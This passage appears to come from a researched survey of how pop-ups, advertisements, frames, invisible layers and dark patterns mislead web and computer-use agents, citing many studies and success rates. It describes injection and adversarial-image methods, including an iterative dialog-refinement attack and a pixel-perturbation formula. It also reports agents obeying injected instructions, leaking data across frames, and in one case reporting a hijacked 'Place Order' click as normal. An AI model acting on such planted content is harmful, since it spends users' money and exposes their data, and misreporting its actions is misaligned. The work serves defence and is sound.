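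They explain the drop by saying that these models had difficulty locating anything on a screen. But if the agents had been trying to click the pop-up and missing, they should have wasted their steps and failed their tasks. When the pop-up's instruction was "click here", GPT-4 Turbo still completed 14% of the tasks, close to the 18% it completed without pop-ups. When the pop-up gave random coordinates, it completed only 2%. This suggests that the model usually ignored the vague instruction but copied coordinates whenever the pop-up supplied them, even useless ones. The evidence is weak, because the difference is only seven tasks against one out of 50. If this explanation is right, the pop-up succeeded partly because it supplied coordinates that the model would otherwise have had to find itself.

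Even when the pop-up's banner read "ADVERTISEMENT" instead of "OK", the agents clicked the pop-up in more than 55% of steps in every test. Instructing the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

### What the agents wrote before they clicked

Each agent had to write down its reasoning before it acted. For each kind of OSWorld agent, Zhang and colleagues read 50 of these notes from successful attacks. About nine in ten mentioned the coordinates or number given in the pop-up's instruction. Screenshot agents also mentioned the "OK" banner in 52% of their notes and the hook in 2%, while set-of-mark agents mentioned the banner in 6% and the hook in 62%. Agents tended to discuss the task in general terms and consider several possible actions when there was no pop-up, but their notes became specific and followed the instruction when there was one.

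Some notes gave no sign of the pop-up. In one case, the user wanted the status of flights from New York to Columbus, Ohio. The agent correctly wrote that it would click the departure field, but the pop-up influenced the coordinates in its action. A monitor that read only the agent's reasoning would have found nothing wrong with that step.

Agents often resisted pop-ups when they had concluded that the task was finished or impossible, when the user wanted information already visible on the page, or when the request named a familiar tool such as the terminal. Pop-ups therefore seem to work best when no other action looks more certain than clicking them.

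### From a rate per step to a rate per task

A rate per step can make a risk look smaller than it is, because a single click may be enough to install malware or spend money. Let p be the chance that the agent clicks the decoy on a step where it is present, and n the number of such steps in the task. The agent avoids the decoy on one step with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, it avoids the decoy on all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one click is

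1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 5% chance of clicking a pop-up at each step where one appears, its chance of getting through ten such steps without clicking is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It therefore clicks at least once in about 40% of these tasks. To reduce that figure to 1%, the click rate per step would have to be about 0.1%.

Steps in the same task are unlikely to be independent, since the model sees much the same page and pop-up each time. In the extreme case, an agent would click at every step of some tasks and never in others, making the rate per task equal to the rate per step. Zhang and colleagues measured both rates in one test, which combined a warning repeated at every step with a slightly reworded pop-up. GPT-4 Turbo clicked on 10.4% of steps and in 44% of tasks, so the risk per task was about four times the risk per step. If steps were independent, the rate per task would be 67%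 with ten exposed steps and 81% with 15, so either the tasks had fewer exposed steps or the clicks were concentrated in some tasks.

### Web tests since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment on newer models with the same tasks, pop-ups and count of steps. *Prismata* (2026) adapts pop-ups from earlier research into new templates. One offers a one-click shortcut, another displays a notice that the task is complete, and a third contains text meant to override the agent's instructions. Most later tests also count tasks instead of steps. Their results can't be compared with the 86% to show whether models have improved, but they help explain when a pop-up works.

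Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, tested models of the same generation as those Zhang and colleagues tested. Their agents read only the accessibility tree, and the pop-ups contained instructions that a human visitor couldn't see. On 114 tasks in a copy of Reddit, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 97.4% of tasks and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 88.5%. Neither model completed any of the users' tasks, although without pop-ups they had completed 21% and 26%. On a copy of a shopping site, the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 42.7%, which the researchers take as a sign that context matters. When they added a second model to watch for attacks and abort the task, no pop-up on the Reddit copy succeeded, but the agents still completed none of the tasks because aborting ended the user's task too.

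*VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-ups on copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News. The pop-ups went beyond asking for a click and gave the agent a harmful task, such as finding a file with bank details and using it to fill in a form. The attacker did not know what the user had asked the agent to do. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the harmful task, and they agreed with human judgements in 98% of the cases checked.

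| Agent | Amazon copy | Booking.com copy | BBC News copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Browser Use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Browser Use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's computer-use framework | 48% | 59% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 in Anthropic's computer-use framework | 6% | 18% | 1% |

GPT-5 also finished the job in at least 84% of cases on each site. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggest that the harness matters a great deal, and Cao and colleagues say Anthropic's framework adds a layer of defence. But the comparison isn't clean because the two frameworks were tested on different cases, and many of the computer-use cases required access to local files or commands.

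Cao and colleagues suggest that rates were lower on the BBC copy because the user wanted only a summary of the day's news, which has little to do with files or forms, and because pop-ups are unusual on that site. They used malicious emails to test more directly whether attacks work better when they are related to the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when asked for a summary. An instruction to send something looks much more plausible to an agent that is already writing messages.

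In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) used a proxy between the agent and the site to insert a pop-up offering free bitcoin, with a large green button that led to a prank website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 97.3% of 112 tasks on copies of popular sites, Qwen2.5-VL in 86.6%, and the small text-only model GPT-OSS in 98.2%.

The agents also showed poor judgement in what they did next. Some noticed that they were on a fake site and tried to leave, but usually ended up on another wrong one. Others carried on with the user's task where they had landed, and one typed "laptop" into the prank site's search bar. Kara and colleagues considered it right to report the task as infeasible at the outset. GPT-4o did so in only 3% of cases, although it eventually reported the task as infeasible in 79%.

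Neither the free-bitcoin box nor Cao and colleagues' pop-ups were tailored to the user's task. The bitcoin box still drew clicks in 87% to 98% of tasks, and Cao and colleagues' pop-ups led GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to attempt the harmful job every time in Browser Use, though Claude did so much less often in Anthropic's framework. In the 2024 experiment, pop-ups with a guessed task drew clicks on only 8% to 54% of steps. Some of the gap may come from counting tasks instead of steps, but layout may also have played a part. Zhang and colleagues placed their pop-ups where there was room, so the agent could carry on with the page around them. Cao and colleagues built the shop and news pages from screenshots, and the agent reached the actual site after it had dealt with the pop-up. Kara and colleagues preferred agents to give up at once, which suggests that their box also offered no safe way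 past. An agent may click a pop-up that blocks the page because it looks like the way through, even if it wouldn't choose that pop-up over the page's own controls. No experiment has yet varied only whether the pop-up blocks the page, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Why a modal is a hard case

Many modals are legitimate. Visitors may have to use one to log in, confirm a delivery address, prove that they are human, give consent or respond to an offer of extras. An agent that ignored all pop-ups would get stuck at each of these. On the mug page, it could not place the order until it had accepted or declined the protection plan.

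The agent therefore has to respond to the box without necessarily following its instructions. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually dealt correctly with harmless pop-ups that had a close button. But the same habit of clearing pop-ups makes agents vulnerable when an attacker made the most prominent button. A real security check and a fake one can have the same wording and layout. They differ in who made them and what the button does, but the agent normally can't see either in its view of the page.

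*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) combined six pop-ups with three harmful requests: to download a file, to log in or to grant an authorisation. Pop-ups disguised as human-verification checks were among the most effective. With the download request, they compromised a computer-use agent in every case and a browser agent in about 95%, averaged over ten or more defences. A pop-up that did poorly with one request could do well with another.

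A fair test of modals has to give the agent a safe way to close them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes such a test. One model reads the three screenshots before the attack, and another writes a blocking modal that fits what the agent is doing. The modal has an accept button and a reject button, and either one closes it, but only accepting counts as a successful attack. This distinguishes an agent that was deceived from one that was only closing the box, which a count of all clicks on a pop-up can't do. The attacker's knowledge is also realistic, because the text is based on the screen and the agent's recent actions, without access to the user's request.

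### Fixed and tailored boxes on newer models

The clearest results for a 2026 model come from tests on phones. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put false dialogs into four Android apps and compared several ways of writing them on 39 tasks. An attack counted as successful if the agent pressed "Accept". The second agent in the table used Gemini 3.1 Pro for planning and a smaller model, UI-Ins-7B, for grounding.

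| How the text was written | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template from an older benchmark | 2.6% | 5.1% | 27.4% |
| One attempt by a language model | 8.5% | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| Refined with PAIR, an earlier method | 59.8% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| Refined with MobileProbe | 88.9% | 95.7% | 92.3% |

MobileProbe first records how the agent does the task without interference. It then looks for a screen where the agent is about to do something consequential and its reasoning is already close to what the attacker wants. A language model writes several dialogs for that screen, and a filter discards those that look or sound out of place. After each live trial, another model grades the agent's response on a four-point scale from ignoring the dialog to following it fully, and MobileProbe rewrites the most promising versions. The search stops at the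 first success or after 15 trials.

The 88.9% is therefore the share of tasks for which a patient attacker found a working dialog, not the chance that an ordinary dialog will fool Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers could run the same agent on the same task and read its reasoning, which an attacker targeting strangers couldn't do. They also assumed the user had installed an unofficial version of the app, so the attacker controlled everything it displayed. On the web, this is closer to a fraudulent site than to an advertisement on an honest one.

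Jin and colleagues attribute the failure of the old templates mainly to their poor fit with the app and the task, which agrees with the effect of the hook in 2024. If a fixed set of pop-ups rarely fools an agent, the reason may therefore be the age of the set more than the agent itself. *SIR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for computer-use agents, though its attacks were not specifically pop-ups. A single handwritten injection worked in 16% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6, 4% on Claude Opus 4.8 and none on Gemini 3.5 Flash, while attacks that adapted to the agent continued to succeed on all three.

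Some fixed pop-ups still work. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, those that asked for a download compromised the browser agent in 92% of cases and the computer-use agent in 82% before any adaptation. After adaptation, every combination of pop-up and request compromised the agent in at least 78% of cases.

Jin and colleagues also compared dialogs with malicious text placed in emails, messages and product pages. After refinement, dialogs succeeded more often on all three agents, and the researchers suggest that agents treat a dialog as a request that needs an answer. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because a dialog needed only one button press to succeed, while the text attacks generally had to produce a result such as a sent message. The text attacks also did better with the old templates.

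Agents may go along with these requests partly because the requests don't conflict with the user's task. Across dialog and text attacks together, those meant to stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from completing the task succeeded in 75% of cases, compared with about 90% for those that stole data or made unauthorised changes. Jin and colleagues reason that an agent is more likely to resist something that contradicts its task than something that only adds a step. Many of these extra steps would be hard for the user to notice. Even after an attack had stolen data or made unauthorised changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 68% of the tasks it could complete without interference.

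## What changes when the control sits in a frame, an advertisement or a layer over the page?

An iframe keeps an advertiser's code away from the shop's page and confines the advertisement to its own rectangle on the screen. But it doesn't restrict what the advertiser shows there or where a click leads. The "Continue to checkout" advertisement on the mug page breaks no browser rule, and shoppers avoid it only by noticing that it is an advertisement.

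An agent sees the frame and the page as one view and can click in either, so how much protection remains depends on how the third party's control got onto the screen.

| Arrangement | What the browser still enforces | What the agent sees | Where the click goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading control inside a frame from another origin | The frame's code can't touch the shop's page | A control like any other, if the harness includes frames | A page of the advertiser's choosing |
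| A control that a third party's script writes into the shop's page | Nothing, because the browser treats the control as the shop's | An ordinary control of the shop | Wherever the script's author chose |
| A transparent layer over a genuine button | Nothing, if a script in the shop's page draws the layer | In a screenshot, only the genuine button | The layer |

### Which browser agents read across frames

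In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They made simple test pages about a fictional Alice, with some of the text in frames. They asked the agents to summarise the page or answer questions about it, and to type into text fields. They also told each agent to do what the page instructed, as a crude stand-in for a prompt injection.

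| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Types into the page when the user asks | Follows the page's instructions in the crude test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | No | After permission to switch modes | After permission to switch modes |
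| Brave Leo AI, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four agents that read frames could also act on the page. The Firefox agent received only the text of the outer page, with no sign that a frame existed, so a decoy in a frame could not have reached the model. But the agents that ignored other sites' frames also ignored frames from the page's own site, so they would be of little use on a checkout page that keeps its payment form in a frame.

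Unusually, Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome couldn't report text in a frame from another origin if a person would have had to scroll inside the frame to see it. This suggests that they saw these frames only in screenshots. A harness builder who removes an advertisement's frame from the page text may therefore leave the decoy in the screenshot.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner then showed how an agent can carry data between a page and a frame inside it. In their attack, the page tells the agent to include the frame's content in its summary and enter that summary into a form, which automatically sends it to the attacker. The page's own code could never have read the frame. The attack worked on Atlas in Agent Mode, and they also made it work in the opposite direction, with a frame taking content from the page around it. This second version matters more for advertisements, because the page around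 an advertisement may show the user's address or order. An attacker could use the same method to make the agent submit a form on another site, although the researchers did not demonstrate that with a working injection.

At the user's request, Claude for Chrome also ran JavaScript inside a frame from another origin, for example to change the background colour. A page's own scripts can't do this.

On these agents, only the model's resistance to injected instructions keeps sites separate. However, the researchers' evidence of an actual breach is limited to Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the necessary abilities but refused the crude instructions, and the researchers didn't try to write better ones. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026),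 the security firm Trail of Bits exploited missing isolation in several agentic browsers to spread false information and leak data between sites.

### What an attacker can do by buying an advertisement

A decoy can take an agent off the shop's page without an injected command if the agent clicks on it. In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often an advertisement could get an agent to click. Their attacker doesn't control the website, knows nothing about the agent and hasn't seen the user's task. The advertisement may contain only text, images and a link, because the researchers assume that advertising platforms don't accept code or hidden content.

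In their tests, Boisvert and colleagues assumed instead that an advertiser could hide instructions in a banner's alternative text or screen-reader label, where an agent would read them and a shopper would not. Which assumption is right depends on what advertising platforms allow. Wang and colleagues used a mock advertising server and acknowledge that a real platform's moderation might block their advertisement.

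The text of the basic advertisement stated that the ad was blocking content needed for the task and that the agent had to close it. The ad offered no product. Its "Close AD" button was the ad's link, so pressing it on a live site would have taken the browser to the attacker's page.

The researchers also tailored the advertisement to the website, still assuming that the attacker didn't know what any particular user wanted. They gave GPT-4o a screenshot and the accessibility tree of the site's homepage, and asked for the ten tasks a visitor was most likely to have. GPT-4o then included these predicted tasks in the advertisement's text. On a classified-ads site, the new text mentioned searching for items, browsing listings and contacting sellers.

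Wang and colleagues tested the advertisements on 72 VisualWebArena tasks and repeated every test three times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the advertisement at any point during the task, so the click rates below are per task.

| Model | What the agent read | Clicked the basic ad | Clicked the fitted ad | Tasks completed without an ad | Tasks completed with the basic ad |
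|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree | 73% | 79% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Tree and screenshot | 94% | 95% | 45% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Set-of-mark | 94% | not tested | 26% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accessibility tree | 38% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tree and screenshot | 67% | 77% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Set-of-mark | 53% | not tested | 21% | 17% |

Fitting the advertisement's text to the site raised click rates most where the basic advertisement had drawn the fewest clicks. Claude's rate rose from 38% to 64% when the agent read only the tree, but GPT-4o with a screenshot already clicked so often that its rate could hardly rise.

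The last two columns show why task success is a poor measure of this harm. GPT-4o with the tree and a screenshot clicked the advertisement in 94% of tasks and still completed as many of them as before. A developer who tracked only task completion would have seen no problem. In two settings, Claude completed more tasks with the advertisement than without it. An advertisement is unlikely to help an agent, so task success probably varies by ten points or more for other reasons.

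The researchers also made recovery easy by having the advertisement disappear after the click while the browser stayed on the page, because they wanted to measure only the first step of an attack. A real click would have taken the agent elsewhere, and Kara and colleagues' agents had trouble getting back. Task success would probably be lower in a live attack, and the click rates in the table don't show how often the attacker's page would obtain data or money.

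Comparisons with other texts show that the agents' clicks depended on what the advertisement said. With the tree and a screenshot, neither model clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement or one that ordered it to discard all its instructions. A virus warning drew clicks from GPT-4o in 21% of tasks and from Claude in 1%. The basic advertisement claimed to be blocking the content but covered only about 8% of the screen, so the claim was evidently enough to draw clicks. This gives some support to the idea that agents click a pop-up because it looks like the way to continue, even when the page is still usable.

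In set-of-mark tests with GPT-4o, enlarging an advertisement from 4% to 8% of the screen raised the share of tasks in which the agent clicked it from 38% to 94%, and enlarging it to 12% made no further difference. The agent also clicked a banner in 77% of tasks and a sidebar in 81%, so the attack didn't depend on a pop-up. Warnings in the agent's instructions had little effect unless they named the "Close AD" button. Even then, GPT-4o clicked in 57% of tasks when the warning was beside the user's request and in 89% when it was in the system prompt.

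UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, was more resistant. On browser tasks from OSWorld, it clicked in 22% to 24% of cases, while GPT-4o clicked in 78% to 96%. Wang and colleagues suggest that UI-TARS is better at staying on task.

The attacker only buys an advertisement, but the experiment's mock server used a script to write it into the page's own DOM, where every kind of harness could read it, instead of placing it in a frame. This setup matches the "Buy Now" button that Iqbal found inside a site's own document, but not an advertisement in a frame from ads.example. Judging by Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Brave Leo AI and Firefox AI Mode would not have received the advertisement if it had been in a frame. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how often a current agent would click.

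### Advertisements with altered pixels

Wang and colleagues worked only with text, but *Magnetic Ads*, a student project by Navot at the University of Washington, used images. The simpler of its two attacks puts fake page elements in an advertisement. Navot asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Molmo where to click to get a deal. For each model, he needed fewer than five attempts to make an advertisement that worked in all three trials, meaning the model's answer was a spot inside the advertisement. These trials show that the attack can work, but three per model are too few to estimate its success rate.

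A human reviewer can easily spot a fake button, so Navot's other attack starts with an ordinary advertisement and alters its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attack needs access to the model's internal calculations, which an attacker has only if the model is open or someone has leaked it.

The method runs the usual training of a model in reverse. In training, a program adjusts the model so that its answers fit the pictures. Here the model stays fixed and the program adjusts the picture. It feeds a screenshot to the model together with a false label stating that the target button lies inside the advertisement. It then calculates the loss L, which measures how far the model's answer is from the false label, and changes each colour value p in the advertisement by a small step ε in the direction that reduces L:

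p ← clip(p − ε · sign(∂L/∂p), p₀ − δ, p₀ + δ)

Here p₀ is the original value, and clipping keeps the new value within δ of it. The program repeats this step many times and changes only pixels inside the advertisement. A smaller δ makes the change harder to see but requires more rounds. When δ was about a tenth of the colour range, 50 rounds were enough, but the picture looked slightly distorted. At about a fiftieth, the change was almost impossible to see, and the program needed about 600 rounds. Making one image with an intermediate setting took 20 minutes on an ordinary laptop.

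A single advertisement could make the model output locations inside the ad for the search bar, the "Add to Cart" button and the "Buy Now" button, so the attacker didn't need to guess which one an agent would look for. Navot reports that the images also worked on other pages and in other positions. But changing the screen resolution, or slightly changing how the model's input was prepared, stopped them from working.

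The model in this experiment was YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector rather than a web agent. Navot had adapted it with about 60 screenshots to recognise four kinds of element on three shopping sites. He expects the method to carry over to large grounding models but didn't test it on one. *WebInject*, an attack described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), applies the same principle to agentic browsers by optimising small changes to the whole page. It also assumes that the attacker has full access to the target system. For closed models, the evidence is still stronger for attacks that use a plainly visible fake button.

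### Clickjacking and the defences against it

A control can also receive a click without being seen. In clickjacking, an attacker's page loads another site, where the visitor is logged in, in a transparent frame. The attacker positions the frame so that one of the site's real buttons lies over some harmless bait. When the visitor tries to click the bait, the browser delivers the click to the invisible button. This doesn't violate the same-origin policy, because only the visitor's click passes between the sites, not code.

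The standard defence lets a site block other sites from framing its pages. The site sends a header with the page, and the browser enforces it. The older header, X-Frame-Options, can forbid framing completely or allow it only on pages of the same origin. The newer frame-ancestors rule, part of a site's Content Security Policy, can also list specific sites that may embed the page. If shop.example forbids framing, an attacker can't load its order page invisibly over a game or a video.

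Framing restrictions work equally well when an agent does the clicking, because the browser never displays the page in the frame. Restrictions on cookies help too, because a page loaded in another site's frame without the user's cookies usually shows nothing personal. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, these two restrictions are why third-party frames on today's web rarely contain secrets.

But these headers control only who may embed a page, not what the page itself embeds. On the mug page, the shop has chosen to display the advertisement and the advertiser is happy to appear there, so neither has any reason to send a header that would prevent it. The headers also have no effect on a layer that a script draws inside the shop's own document, because that layer needs no frame.

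An attacker can also use an agent to attack a site without framing it. Clickjacking relies on a hidden frame because the attacker's code can't operate the target site directly and has to trick the user into clicking. An agent that obeys injected instructions can open that site in an ordinary tab and press the button there. This would look like a normal visit by a logged-in user, and the site's framing rules wouldn't apply.

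Agents that read code may also respond differently to invisible frames. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas and Claude for Chrome had access to hidden elements on a page. Such an agent might notice a transparent frame that a person would miss, but it might also select a button inside that frame by its reference. The attacker then wouldn't need to line the button up with bait.

### The gap between looking and clicking

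A person watches the page while moving the mouse and may stop if something jumps into the way. Many agents look once, think, and then click on a page that they no longer see. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. If the harness takes the screenshot at time T_obs and performs the click at T_act, the gap is

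Δ = T_act − T_obs

The delay between the agent's observation of the page (T_obs) and its action (T_act) averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Security engineers call the weakness this creates a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because a program relies on a check after the thing it checked may have changed. In Xu's definition, an attack succeeds when the agent's chosen point lies inside the intended element at T_obs but inside an attacker's element at T_act. The model has read the page and aimed correctly, so better recognition of decoys would not have helped.

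Harmless page changes can cause the same mistake. If an advertisement above the "Place order" button finishes loading during the gap and pushes the button down, the agent's coordinates may now point at the advertisement.

Xu tested three deliberate changes, each starting one second after the screenshot. One opened a window across the whole screen. Another raised a hidden window over the "Place Order" button of a test checkout page. The third, the page-change attack, covered the whole page with a transparent layer that sent the order form to the attacker's address when the agent clicked. The table shows how often each change captured the click, with 45 trials for each model and attack.

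| Change during the gap | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window across the whole screen | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100% | 91% | 100% |

The page-change attack worked on Claude in all 15 trials for each of three tasks, and the agent reported that it had clicked "Place Order". The raised window was less reliable on the other models because Xu had positioned it where Claude usually clicks. GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus clicked slightly lower and often missed it. A layer across the whole page doesn't need to be positioned so precisely.

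Small notices drew no clicks. A banner in the corner didn't cover the real button, and when a warning dialog appeared in the middle of the screen, Claude usually reported that it couldn't continue, which stopped the task without redirecting it.

These success rates assume an attacker who already runs code in the user's session, for example through a malicious browser extension. An extension that can add a layer to the checkout page can also change where the page's form sends its data before the agent arrives. The transparent layer also doesn't depend on the gap between the screenshot and the click, since it wouldn't have shown in the screenshot even if it had been there from the start. The raised window is better evidence of a timing problem, because the agent could have seen it in a later screenshot.

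The attack would be easier to mount through another company's script that a shop includes in its page, since that script can draw a layer across the page without any malware on the user's computer. A script confined to an advertisement's frame can't draw outside that frame, so it couldn't mount the attack this way.

Xu's proposed defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one given to the model. It first compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical, and cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. It then checks the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels there have changed noticeably. Finally, it looks for new windows with titles containing words such as "warning" or "security". The whole process takes less than a tenth of a second and doesn't call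 the model again.

With Claude, the check stopped every attack that used a visible window, including those with small notices, and it raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. But Xu ran those trials on a quiet desktop. On the 1,920 by 1,080 test screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square of roughly 64 by 64. A single animated advertisement could change more than that between the two screenshots. On a busy shopping page, the check might therefore cancel so many clicks that someone would have to loosen it.

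The check cancelled only one click in 45 against the transparent layer, and Xu attributes that one to a flicker in the browser. The layer did not change the page's appearance, so the two screenshots looked the same.

As future work, Xu suggests adding a comparison of the page's DOM before and after the gap. This would reveal a new layer, but not one that was already there when the agent first looked. RunAgent SuperBrowser's check of the front-most interactive element at the click point might catch both kinds, if the harness counts the layer as interactive and the layer isn't labelled "Place order". An attacker who can write the layer into the page can also give it that label.

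## Do agents fall for the deceptive designs that sites use on people?

Shop.example itself offers the protection plan on the mug page, so no attacker or advertiser is needed. Limiting which sites the agent may visit wouldn't remove the plan, since the user sent the agent to that shop. Dark patterns like this one are also much better documented on real sites than attacks written for agents. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer-protection networks. The review found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it covered, and more than one on 67%.

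Designers made these patterns for people. Unlike the pop-ups in the 2024 experiment, they don't restate the agent's task or include instructions on where to click, so their effect depends on how an agent normally picks its next action.

### What each design does to an agent's choice

A preselected add-on relies on the shopper overlooking a ticked box. An agent may well see the box and still leave it ticked, because it is looking for the next action that advances its task, and leaving the box ticked requires no action. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted a ticked box that allowed the site to share the user's information, but left it ticked. One reasoned that it had nothing to do there because the box was already ticked.

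When a site slips an extra item into the basket, clicking "Place order" still looks like the right next step, but it now buys something the user didn't ask for. The agent has to compare the basket with the user's request before clicking. In another of Tang and colleagues' tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a duplicate item in the basket and checked out anyway.

A cookie pop-up can steer an agent towards accepting by making "Accept all" more prominent than the refusal and by making the refusal take more steps. Colour and size can influence an agent that works from screenshots, but an agent that reads the accessibility tree gets each button as one plain line of text. Extra steps affect every agent. On the shop that Ersoy and colleagues built, the cookie pop-up shows "Accept All" immediately and puts the refusal behind "More options", so an agent that wants to refuse has to guess where to look and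 take extra steps. The extra steps may matter more than the prominence, since all six agents in Tang and colleagues' tests resisted a design that only made one option more prominent.

Disguised advertisements exploit the shortcuts agents use to choose between products. Ersoy and colleagues' shop always lists a sponsored item first, however the visitor sorts the results. An agent that sorts by price and takes the top result will buy the advertiser's product and may report that it found the cheapest one. GPT-4o took a similar shortcut for one purchase in Tang and colleagues' tests, explaining that it was selecting the first item with a reasonable price.

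### TrickyArena

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena to measure these effects. It has four working websites: a shop, a health portal, a music-streaming service and a news site. The sites contain 14 dark patterns that the researchers can switch on and off. A program logs the agent's clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it did what the pattern's designer wanted. For example, if the shop adds a warranty to the basket, the agent counts as having fallen for the pattern only if it leaves the warranty there and presses the checkout button.

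The study used six agents running on GPT-4o. Each agent attempted 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. On average, the agents fell for the pattern in 41% of runs, but the rate for individual agents ranged from 12% to 72%.

| Agent | Fell for the pattern | Avoided it and completed the task | Avoided it but failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 16% | 12% |
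| Browser Use | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 16% | 38% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| WebArena | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The first three agents completed 72% to 76% of tasks when the sites had no dark patterns, while two academic agents, WebArena and VisualWebArena, completed about 31%. The finding that more capable agents are more susceptible is based on this difference. But every agent completed the task and avoided the pattern, as a user would want, in only 13% to 22% of runs. When the weaker agents avoided a pattern, it was mostly because they failed the task. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings of such failures and found that in most of them, the agent got stuck at an obstacle or gave up before the pattern could take effect, while a minority showed deliberate avoidance.

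Adding more deceptive patterns to a page generally reduced task success. Some patterns that had never worked alone on an agent worked in combination. Skyvern refused a pop-up for a health app when it appeared alone, but accepted it when the site also displayed another pop-up and a blocking modal. Browser Use ignored a news site's request for donations until the site also displayed three modals. It then opened several modals at once and clicked "donate now" behind them, which a person couldn't have done. The researchers examined only these two cases in detail, so they don't show how often patterns interact this way.

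TrickyArena has no human comparison, as the paper's reviewers pointed out, so the 41% doesn't show whether agents do worse than people.

### Where the figures of 70% and 31% come from

Agents fell for deceptive designs 70% of the time and people 31% of the time, according to figures cited in *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents. The figures come from *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), a benchmark of 700 tasks. Each task combines a goal, such as buying a bouquet for less than $30, with a dark pattern that the agent can avoid while still reaching the goal. Language models generated candidate tasks on invented websites, and human checkers discarded almost 70% of them, leaving 600. The other 100 tasks use archived copies of real sites. Every agent attempted each task ten times, with a limit of 15 steps.

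The table gives the share of attempts in which the pattern worked. "Basic harness" means the simple harness the researchers adapted from an earlier project.

| Agent | Generated sites | Archived real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic harness | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, basic harness | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic harness | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5, basic harness | 70.8% | 69.9% |
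| Claude Sonnet 4 in Magnitude | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| OpenAI o3 in Browser Use | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

Agents fell for the deceptive patterns about twice as often as people did. The average rate across all six agents was 71% on generated sites and 66% on real ones, compared with 31% for people on the generated sites. The four agents in the basic harness fell for the patterns over 70% of the time on generated sites, but only GPT-4o exceeded 70% on real ones.

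Without the patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks on the generated sites, so the tasks themselves weren't the problem. On a smaller set of 60 tasks, agents built by model developers did somewhat better than those in the table. Patterns worked on Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, in 47% of cases and on OpenAI's in 42%, but these agents also failed more than a quarter of the tasks outright.

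The human figures come from 200 people recruited online, who used the same interface and received the same instructions as the agents. Cuvin and colleagues didn't mention dark patterns to the participants. They weren't spending their own money, so they may have been less careful than real shoppers.

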